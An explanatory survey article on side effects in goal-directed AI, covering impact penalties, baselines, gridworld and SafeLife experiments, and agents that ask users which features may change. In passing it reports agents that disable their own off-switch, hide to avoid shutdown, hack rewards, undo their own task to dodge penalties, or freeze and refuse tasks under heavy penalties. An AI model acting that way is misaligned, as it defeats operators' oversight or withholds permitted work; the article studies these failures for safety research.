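# Avoiding harmful side effects in goal-directed AI, and how this relates to reliability, trust and engineering safety

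## Why a system that pursues a goal causes side effects

In artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change that a system causes while carrying out a task but was not asked to make. For example, a delivery robot might scuff a wall, or a program that tidies a disk might delete a file somebody still needed. A side effect is negative if someone affected by it would not want it. Side effects became a named research problem in AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed them first among five open problems about accidents. The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Olah (2016), announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described the five problems as minor at the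 time but important for future systems. Some of these systems now have access to people's files and accounts.

People have since defined safety from side effects in at least four ways: changing as little as possible, leaving alone what people value or have not authorised the AI to change, behaving as people expect, and keeping the risk of the whole surrounding system acceptable. These definitions all respond to the same mechanism, which takes a few terms to describe.

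### Agents, rewards and harnesses

An agent is an AI system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal. The usual formal description comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores called rewards. At each step, the agent receives the state *s* of the world, which for a robot includes its own position and that of everything else in the room. The agent draws an action *a* from its policy π(*a*|*s*), the rule that links states to actions. It then collects a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and the world passes into a new state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses this notation. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

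Many current agents are instead built around a large language model, which on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers add a harness, the software that gives it tools and controls how they run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness writes the prompts, calls the tools, keeps track of the state, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering each step. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) makes a distinction that matters for safety, in which the model proposes the next step and the harness determines what the model sees and can do. For example, the AI company Anthropic describes its programming tool Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

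For such an agent, the state consists of files, mailboxes and databases, and an action is a tool call. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tool calls into pure, read, write and destructive, and only the last two alter anything outside the agent. In everyday use, the agent usually works from an instruction such as "free up some disk space" rather than a reward function. A language model interprets that instruction with a lot of learned common sense that a robot with a bare reward function lacks, but the instruction is still incomplete in the same way a reward function is.

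### The vase, the omelette and the frame problem

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose designer wants it to move a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

Suppose that delivering the box earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the straight path takes 10 steps and the path around the vase takes 12. The straight path is then worth 0.99¹⁰, about 0.904, and the detour 0.99¹², about 0.886. A robot that maximises reward takes the straight path, for a gain of less than 0.02. It would do the same however valuable the vase was, because the vase is not part of the reward. Two outcomes that differ only in the vase get the same score, so even a tiny advantage on the task decides the choice. Better training does not help, because it makes the robot more reliable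 at finding the straight path, whereas a poorly trained robot might take the detour by luck.

A penalty of 0.05 for breaking the vase would be enough to make this robot go around it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list every such possibility in advance. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", which is very hard to put into a formula.

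Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to do more harm than good on average, because the existing state of a place tends to reflect what people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) adds that the vase is intact because the people who live there have been walking around it. Since the room is already the way they want it, nothing reminds them to tell the robot to avoid the vase.

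The same gap appears in office software. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to manage disk space by archiving old files. The agent optimises for storage, and the archiving uses so much processing power and memory that the whole system slows down.

Not all destruction is a side effect, though. Krakovna and colleagues pair the vase example with an agent whose task is to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a strict rule against irreversible change would protect the vase but also forbid the omelette, however large the reward for making it. In a plain-language *AI Safety* post about the same work, Krakovna (2018) defines a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. By this definition, breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around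 it, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not.

Calling side effects "unnecessary" works well for these two cases but less well for others. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because every road to its destination has puddles. The splashing is unavoidable, yet it would be odd to call it part of the journey. Research on intention offers better tests. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) formalises an old ethical principle that distinguishes harm done as a means from harm done in passing. It treats an effect as a side effect if the agent could still reach its goal with the affected things removed. The car would still arrive if there were no pedestrians, so the splashing is a side effect, but breaking the eggs is not, because an omelette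 needs eggs. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a similar test that compares actions. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing it under some other action would make that action just as good. If the detour were also guaranteed to break the vase, it would still be two steps longer, so the agent did not take the shortcut in order to break the vase. Both tests separate whether an effect is a side effect from whether the agent could have avoided it.

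The difficulty of listing every vase resembles an older problem in logic, the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how to describe what an action changes without also writing down everything it leaves alone. *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Adding a statement for each non-effect would fill this gap, but M actions and N properties would require almost M × N statements. Logicians eventually found workable ways to express a default rule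 that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The entry treats the technical problem as more or less solved.

Amodei and colleagues mention the connection to the frame problem in a footnote, as an intuition. Shah and colleagues make it explicit, noting that rewards tend to specify what to do and omit what not to do. The parallel is useful but imperfect, because the logician's default concerns what *will* stay the same, while the designer of a reward has to convey what *should*. A robot that correctly predicts it will break the vase has no frame problem in the logician's sense, but it may still break the vase. The closest counterpart to the logical default would be a presumption that change is bad unless the task calls for it. Impact penalties apply this idea by reducing the reward when the system changes things.

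Philosophers also drew a wider problem from the technical one. They ask how an agent could ever establish which consequences of its actions are relevant, and this question remains open. The encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard while a spoon is in the cup. The spoon moves too, though the robot's goal had nothing to do with spoons. So even an agent with flawless instructions about spoons could disturb one that it never checked for.

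### Three definitions

Everyone counts the vase as a side effect. Disagreement starts further out, over whether the fault has to lie in the objective.

Amodei and colleagues say that a negative side effect arises when the designer writes an objective that focuses on one task and ignores other parts of a large environment that it may be harmful to change. This definition excludes damage caused by an agent that had a sound objective but inadequate knowledge.

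Saisubramanian and colleagues instead define negative side effects by their outcome, as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. They attribute these effects mostly to incomplete knowledge, since no model of the open world contains everything. They cite a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. This broad definition covers nearly everything a householder would complain about, but it does not specify whose desires count when people disagree or which component to repair.

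In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) focus on the side effects that would still occur if the agent's learning algorithm were replaced with an oracle that always finds the best policy for the given reward. They divide the reward into a part for the task and a part for how to behave in the environment regardless of the task. They consider the second part far easier to get wrong because it has to cover everything else that can happen.

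The splashing car counts under all three definitions, provided its objective is travel time alone. The vacuum cleaner counts under Saisubramanian and colleagues' definition but fails Lindner and colleagues' oracle test, because if its reward measured dirt on the floor, a perfect optimiser would have steered around the mess. The oracle test also includes an agent that exploits a bug in a video game to raise its score, since a perfect optimiser would do the same, but Amodei and colleagues classify that separately as reward hacking. The broad sense is more practical for agents already in use, because the owner of a broken vase can rarely tell whether the reward or the agent's knowledge was at fault.

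### Kinds of side effect, and failures that resemble them

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by seven properties: severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity, observability and exclusivity.

The severity of side effects ranges from mild to safety-critical. A self-driving car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals is a safety-critical case and needs a redesign before it returns to the road. A car that splashes pedestrians does real harm, but few operators would withdraw a fleet over it, and Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects lie in this middle range. Reversibility depends partly on who is available to help. A robot that marks a wall may need a person to repaint it, while nobody can restore a broken vase. Avoidability matters because, when a side effect is unavoidable, someone has to decide how much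 of the task to give up to reduce the damage, often with the two measured in different units. Even when a robot can observe a side effect, such as a scratch it has just made on the wall, it may have no information that anybody minds.

The frequency of a side effect depends on the setting. A robot that dirties rugs by pushing boxes over them will do so constantly in a carpeted building and almost never elsewhere. Stochasticity describes whether the effect always occurs under given conditions or only sometimes. Exclusivity describes whether the effect prevents the agent from finishing its task. Effects that don't interfere with the task are harder to identify at design time, presumably because tests of task performance don't reveal them.

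Several other failures look like side effects but need different remedies. In reward hacking, the agent scores well without doing the job. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that earns reward for detecting no messes, so it covers them with material it cannot see through. An agent that causes a side effect usually does the job but damages something else. Unsafe exploration is damage during learning, when an agent tries actions to find out what they do, and it may happen even if the objective is entirely correct. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. In misuse, a person intends the harm, so it is not a side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues also set aside harm from deliberate attacks on the system.

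Side effects are harder to distinguish from plain incompetence. A robot that drops the box has failed at its task, and calling that a side effect adds nothing. But Saisubramanian and colleagues do count it as a side effect when a robot slips and scratches the wall. They also count the case of a vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked onto it, a problem that emerged only once the product reached Asia. Amodei and colleagues would probably have classed that case under distributional shift, another of their five problems, which covers errors in conditions unlike those of training. Clumsiness and ignorance can both cause side effects, so the useful check is whether the harm reached something beyond the task.

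### Side effects without a wrong goal

Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that a side effect does not prove that a system is misaligned, meaning that it has the wrong goal. Their main example comes from Boston, where the company nuTonomy was testing self-driving taxis that it had earlier run in Singapore. The cars stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The Drive reported in *NuTonomy’s Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks* that the system treated a lone gull as an object it could ignore, but a dozen together as one large unidentifiable obstacle. Passengers want a car to avoid obstacles, but the system lacked the information that gulls leave if a car creeps towards them. Engineers programmed the cars to creep towards gulls and did not change the goal.

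The puddles are a slightly better example than the stalled taxi, which mostly harms its own task. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that users who learn that a side effect is unavoidable may accept the system as it is, and then it makes little sense to call the system misaligned with them. But nobody asks the pedestrians whether they accept being splashed. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, the harms that an activity imposes on others. A car can closely follow its passenger's wishes and still splash people on the pavement.

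A side effect is still some evidence of a wrong goal, because misaligned systems produce more side effects. But the evidence is weak, and misjudging the cause can make things worse. If nuTonomy's engineers had assumed the objective was wrong and added a penalty for disturbing the surroundings, the car would have been even more likely to wait for the gulls to leave.

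## The view that a safe system changes as little as possible

Between about 2015 and 2021, several research groups proposed penalizing agents for disturbing their surroundings as a general remedy for side effects, despite cases like nuTonomy's taxis. In their view, a safe system does its task and otherwise leaves the world roughly as it would have been. They mostly studied agents that learn from rewards in small simulated worlds. Parts of their work have since reappeared in proposals for agents that run on language models.

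### The case for penalising change in general

The main argument is that designers can't list everything a robot should avoid damaging, but a penalty on change in general covers even the things they would forget. It also covers many harmless changes, so the robot will sometimes be slower or more cautious than necessary, but that is usually less harmful than breaking a vase. The penalty also suits a world that people have already arranged to their liking.

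In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe reward design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct it for the next round. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designers can fix the reward and try again, but if it breaks expensive equipment, correcting the reward won't undo the damage. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has yet specified that goal correctly.

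Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) had already argued in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that very powerful systems should be designed to have little impact. A system given the goal of filtering spam, for example, could achieve it by shutting down the internet. The more a system can do, the more safety conditions it needs to rule out such actions. A low-impact system would instead filter a few more messages and do nothing drastic. They write the agent's utility as *U* = *u* − μ*R*, where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. They also cap *u* so that no amount of success can outweigh an enormous impact.

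### The penalty and its baseline

Krakovna and colleagues express the same idea as a reward that the agent receives at every step, a form that according to Lindner and colleagues covers most proposals in the literature:

total reward = *r*(*s*, *a*) − β × *d*(actual state; baseline state)

Here *r* is the ordinary task reward. The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, the deviation measure *d* is the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and the weight β converts that distance into lost reward. With a moderate β, the penalty outweighs the couple of steps saved by breaking the vase, but not the whole reward for making the omelette.

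The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was before the agent acted. This works when only the agent changes the environment, but it can fail when other things change too. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated sushi restaurant on a small grid. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to walk to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. The starting state can't be restored once the person has eaten the sushi, so an agent penalized for departures from that state has an incentive to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

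The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the actual world with the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. Armstrong and Levinstein had used a stricter version, in which nobody ever switches the system on. To define that possibility precisely, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The system then compares the world in which the signal arrived with the world in which it did not.

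The inaction baseline has its own fault because it can encourage offsetting, in which an agent undoes the result of its own task. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a vase on the conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent lifts it off, which earns a reward. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the rescue makes the world differ from the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every step while the vase stays whole. It can collect its reward and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

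Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once, when it lifts the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. But harm is often delayed. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase. The remedy is to simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting from the state after the action and the other from the state without it, and compare them.

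### Measuring the deviation

The deviation measures that Krakovna and colleagues compare all depend on what the agent could still do from a given state. Two of them use reachability. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for reaching *y*

where *N* is the number of steps the journey takes. If γ is 1, this is simply the probability of ever getting there. If γ is below 1, a slow journey counts for less, so the agent also pays for changes that it could undo with some effort.

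Unreachability is the plainest measure, and equals 1 − *R*(actual; baseline). It asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Relative reachability asks how many states the agent has put out of reach:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(baseline; *x*) − *R*(actual; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over every state *x*, and |*S*| is the number of states. Attainable utility replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of *n* auxiliary reward functions, which may have nothing to do with the task, and *V*ᵢ(*x*) is the most that the agent could earn from state *x* if it pursued the *i*-th of them:

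*d* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*V*ᵢ(baseline) − *V*ᵢ(actual)|

The method that penalises changes in these values is attainable utility preservation.

The vertical bars mean that the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues justify this with the case of an agent that predicts its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would let the agent keep abilities it would otherwise lose, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalize hiding. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains also discourages the agent from making desirable changes.

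A room with three vases illustrates how the reachability measures differ. Suppose that nothing in the room moves by itself and that each vase is either whole or broken, which gives eight possible states. The agent can break vases but not mend them. It can reach all eight states while the three vases are whole, four after one breakage, two after the second and one after the third. With the stepwise baseline and γ = 1, the relative reachability penalty is therefore 4/8 = 0.5 for the first vase, 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the third. The unreachability penalty is 1 each time, because each breakage makes the baseline state unreachable. If the agent instead topples a shelf and breaks all three vases in a single movement, the unreachability penalty is still 1, the same as for one vase, while the relative reachability penalty is 0.875.

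The weight β determines how these numbers affect the agent's behaviour. If a detour around a vase reduces the agent's reward by 2, β must exceed 4 for the agent to spare the first vase, since 0.5 × 4 = 2. It must exceed 16 for the agent to spare the last one. If instead the task requires breaking one object in the same intact room and earns a reward of 10, β must stay below 20, or the agent will refuse the task. To get both behaviours, a designer must choose a weight between 16 and 20. With a fourth vase, the penalty for the last breakage would be only 0.0625 before weighting, so β would have to exceed 32 and no weight could produce both behaviours.

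An attainable utility penalty could be made equal for every vase. With one auxiliary reward for each of the three vases, scaled so that a whole vase is worth 1 and a broken one 0, each breakage would add a third to the penalty. But the designer would have to list the vases, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure with a simple learning agent, averaging over 20 runs. Besides the worlds with the sushi and the vase on the belt, they used one in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. On either path, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and cannot restore the starting state, so both paths get the maximum penalty under the unreachability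 measure.

The results mostly matched the theory. In the sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility led to interference only with the starting-state baseline. On the vase belt, most penalties with the inaction baseline led to offsetting, but none with the stepwise baseline did. In the box world, unreachability failed with every baseline, while the other two measures came close to the best possible score. Relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all three faults with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability with the plain inaction baseline also avoided them, because lifting a vase off the belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty without discounting.

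These experiments demonstrate specific faults in worlds designed to show them. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what they really wanted, side effects included. A real designer doesn't have such a measure, and could put it directly into the reward if they did.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar study of attainable utility preservation in five small worlds, with 30 auxiliary reward functions drawn at random. The full method passed all five tests. An ordinary learning agent without a penalty wedged a crate in a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The researchers then changed one design choice at a time. With the starting state as its baseline, the agent stopped a pallet on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. When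 it was penalized only for losses of ability, it disabled the off-switch.

Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate, even though none of them was about crates in corners. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that goals are correlated, so an action that ruins the agent's prospects for one goal tends to ruin them for many others. If that holds generally, a designer who doesn't know the right goal can still protect the agent's ability to achieve it by preserving its ability to achieve arbitrary goals.

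### SafeLife

Gridworlds with a few dozen states and one possible accident per level provide only weak evidence about how agents will behave in complicated environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red patterns. Nearby green patterns are fragile and do not affect the reward, so disrupting them is a side effect, like breaking the vase. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new living cells at random.

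In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. Random reward functions over billions of states would have been almost impossible to learn, so they used a single auxiliary reward that the agent learned for itself. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number. Over the next million steps, it learned how high it could push that number. It then trained on the real task, with a penalty for actions that changed its ability to raise the number. They compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and scored side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without any agent.

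| Task | Side effects relative to the agent without a penalty | Task reward relative to the agent without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells nearby | 28% | higher |
| Remove red patterns | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with random spawners | 39% | 111% |

The agent trained with attainable utility preservation did less damage than the agent without the penalty on all four tasks, and earned less reward on only one. Turner and colleagues also tested a cruder agent that was penalized for every cell that differed from its initial state. On two of the three tasks without spawners, it did less damage than attainable utility preservation but earned less reward. On the fourth task, where spawners constantly change the surroundings, it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

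The SafeLife results are the best evidence that an impact penalty can work outside toy examples, but they have limitations. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, the opposite of the gridworld result, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. When they raised the weight of the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

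### Preserving future tasks

The last major variant explains why reachable states matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. An agent that breaks the vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent a bonus based on how well it could carry out a randomly chosen future task, where each task is to reach a particular state.

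On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere, because future tasks involving the sushi become impossible once somebody eats it. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing so far. The real agent earns the bonus for a future task only if the idle one could complete it too, so it gains nothing by saving sushi that the person would have eaten anyway. In worlds without randomness, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

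An exact version of the method caused no interference in the sushi world and no side effects in the worlds small enough to compute. The exact calculation ran out of memory on a harder puzzle with three boxes, but a neural-network approximation could handle it. The approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the bonus. These researchers chose the highest weight at which the agent still completed its task, a method that a real designer could copy.

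### Objections and replies

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible standard. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, which will probably crash if it stops acting. The stepwise baseline then uses that crash as the standard of comparison at every moment. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted that, on a winding road, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because its baseline is a crash anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley suggest that taking its hands off the wheel might count as such an agent's least disruptive option.

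The future-task paper argues that a baseline doesn't have to be safe. It only has to represent what happens by default, so that the agent is not responsible for outcomes it did not cause. This is a good answer for a bystander, such as the agent in the sushi restaurant, but a poor one for a driver, who by any ordinary standard causes the crash by letting go of the wheel. The designer could choose a better default, such as following the road, but that takes expert knowledge of each task. Lindner and colleagues conclude that impact penalties can't control anything that needs continuous attention until this problem is solved.

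Another objection is that some offsetting is desirable. In an example from the future-task paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for this when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but it also makes the agent in the conveyor belt example put the rescued vase back on the belt.

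Krakovna and colleagues recommend keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward, so that the agent gets a reward at every moment the vase is off the belt, not just once for lifting it. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no goal state to reward, and that an agent that keeps getting rewards for a completed task has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model of the task instead. This would forbid the agent to undo the consequences of reaching its goal, such as by breaking the rescued vase, but let it undo everything else, such as by closing the door. They leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem.

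Chaotic environments pose a different problem. Where tiny disturbances grow, as in the weather, every action leads to a world that differs from the baseline in countless details. The agent then receives a large penalty for anything it does, and it minimizes the penalty by doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that better prediction makes this worse, because an agent that can trace the distant consequences of taking a step is penalized for more of them.

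Armstrong and Levinstein had anticipated this problem. They imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast and thereby changes the result of a close election. They argue that this should not count as high impact, because many other small events could have done the same. They propose comparing probabilities rather than particular outcomes. The agent would track millions or billions of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai, and be penalized only if its presence shifts their probabilities. An AI that took over the world could hardly avoid shifting some of them. Lindner and colleagues found the idea promising but in 2021 knew of no penalty that used it. SafeLife scores agents in a similar way, by averaging over 1,000 states with the agent's actions and 1,000 without them, but Wainwright and Eckersley intended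 that calculation for testing, not training.

The penalty's weight is also hard to choose. A cautious designer might start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next one might skip past the safe range. The vase example shows how narrow that range can be. They also doubt that a safe range always exists, because news that the AI had done anything at all might affect economic policy or the future of the field. Turner and colleagues are more optimistic because gradual lowering seemed to work in their gridworlds, though those worlds contained few surprises.

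Even a well-chosen weight rules out tasks whose purpose is a large effect, such as deflecting an asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a way around this in which two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each evaluates its choices only in worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser would miss, so each can give its correct answer and still count as low-impact, but together the two answers aim the laser at the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can find out that the other is running. It also shows how several low-impact systems could together have a large effect that nobody wanted.

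### Whether impact can be measured without values

The most serious objection is that the amount of change does not determine how bad it is. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for production, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction might produce a little waste that is mostly toxic, and another a lot of harmless oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction. Adjusting the size of the penalty does not help, because a large penalty shuts the plant down and a small one still allows toxic waste. The penalty also discourages good side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

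The example somewhat understates what the better measures can do, since relative reachability, for instance, doesn't measure impact by mass. Poison that kills the fish in a river removes many possible futures, and a measure of lost options would detect some of that loss. The SafeLife agent protected green patterns without any information about which patterns mattered. So a measure with no explicit values can sometimes identify damage.

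*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training neural networks to care for others, points out that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method both protect the agent's own options. These methods therefore protect people's interests only where harming those interests also reduces what the agent can do. For example, a robot could lock a door to which only it has the key. The residents would lose the use of a room, but the robot could still do everything it could before. Poison that harms people but not a plant's equipment could go unpenalized for the same reason.

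A designer can build values into the attainable utility penalty by choosing auxiliary rewards that reflect what people care about. Lindner and colleagues accept this, but point out that those rewards are then as easy to get wrong as the original one. Even a rough and partly mistaken set of auxiliary rewards may still prevent more damage than no penalty at all. But their argument gives reason to doubt that a measure can work without anyone deciding what matters.

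### What became of the idea

In work from 2025 and 2026, the penalty mostly appears as one component of a larger design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses it in an agent that is meant to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. The agent has five utilities, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot outweigh a violation of the others. The impact term is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that cannot observe everything, and it measures how much an action changes the agent's expectations about a set of auxiliary utilities.

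Nayebi proves that if the agent learns these utilities with small errors and plans almost optimally, its probability of acting without approval, lying or taking an irreversible step has an upper bound that shrinks with the errors. The proof does not cover how to obtain accurate utilities. Its one-round version also assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, which is false in a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt moves the food. Ranking caution above the task can also block the task. If one of the auxiliary utilities depends on having whole eggs, an agent that follows the ranking strictly would seem unable to make an omelette. Nayebi suggests that a language model could calculate the impact term from distances between its internal representations, but lists long tasks with tools and open-ended actions such as writing code as unfinished work.

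Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the same kind of penalty to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from several smaller models, and penalise an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a designated cautious action. The penalty's weight rises after each harmful outcome and falls after harmless ones, so nobody has to guess it in advance. In text-based adventure games with moral choices, this reduced ethical violations and kept their rate close to a preset target.

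This is a practical answer to the tuning problem, but it learns from violations after they happen, so Overman and Bayati consider it less suitable for rare catastrophes. The method also depends on value judgments, since the overseeing models score things like harm and honesty, and someone has to define what counts as a violation.

Reversibility, the oldest part of this view, is now assessed for individual tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a guard named POLAR that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. It also describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, which lets a provider label a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels are advisory, so the safety of a harness that relies on them depends on how accurately the provider has labeled the tool.

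## The view that a safe system leaves alone what people value or have not authorised

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in order to avoid negative externalities, which are harms to people who take no part in an activity, as when smoke from a factory dirties the neighbours' washing. An impact penalty also discourages welcome changes, though they wrote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

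This view therefore defines safety by the interests of the people affected, or by what they have permitted, rather than by how much the system changes. The two standards usually agree, but an action can violate one without violating the other. For example, a guest might tidy the host's desk without permission but do no harm, or follow the host's instructions and still ruin something the host had forgotten about.

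Either way, the agent needs information that nobody has given it. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers proposed four sources: the user's answers to questions, the state people have left their surroundings in, the reward the designer wrote, and feedback on the agent's actions.

### Asking which features may change

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe the world as a list of features, such as the position of each box and whether each door is open. The agent knows that it may change some features, called free, and that it may not change others, called locked. The rest are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user tells it otherwise.

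In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require it to open a door, and some also require it to move a box that might contain something fragile. The user knows what the boxes contain, but the robot does not.

Asking about every unknown feature would be "unbearably tedious" for the user, so the robot first works out which ones matter. It plans as if all of them were free to change and notes which ones the best plan changes. It then locks some of those features, plans again, and repeats this until no new features turn up. In the example, this leaves the carpet, one door and two boxes. The robot never needs to ask about the third box, because no answers to the other questions would make moving it worthwhile.

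The robot may still be unable to ask about every relevant feature. Zhang and colleagues let it ask one question about a few features, and choose the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much worse the robot does than if it had asked the best alternative question. Suppose it can ask about two features. Reaching the switch takes 5 minutes if the robot may both dirty the carpet and move a box, 6 if it may only dirty the carpet, 7 if it may only open the door, and 20 if it may do none of these. Asking about the carpet and the box could allow the fastest route. But if the user forbids dirtying the carpet, the robot needs 20 minutes, when asking about the door might have cut that to 7, so the worst-case regret is 13 minutes. Asking about the carpet and the door is better, because its worst-case regret is only 1 minute.

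In simulated offices with ten randomly placed carpets, this method found the same questions as an exhaustive search in much less time. Sometimes, though, no plan avoids the unknown features. For these cases, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, describes an agent that asks about as few features as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

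### Reading preferences from the state of the world

A robot might not need to ask about the vase if it can work out why the vase is still whole. Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. The robot observes a single state *s*₀ and assumes that a resident, Alice, has been acting there for some number of steps. For each candidate reward function θ that Alice might have been pursuing, it calculates how probable the present state would be:

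*p*(*s*₀ | θ) = the sum, over every history that ends in *s*₀, of the probability of that history if Alice was pursuing θ

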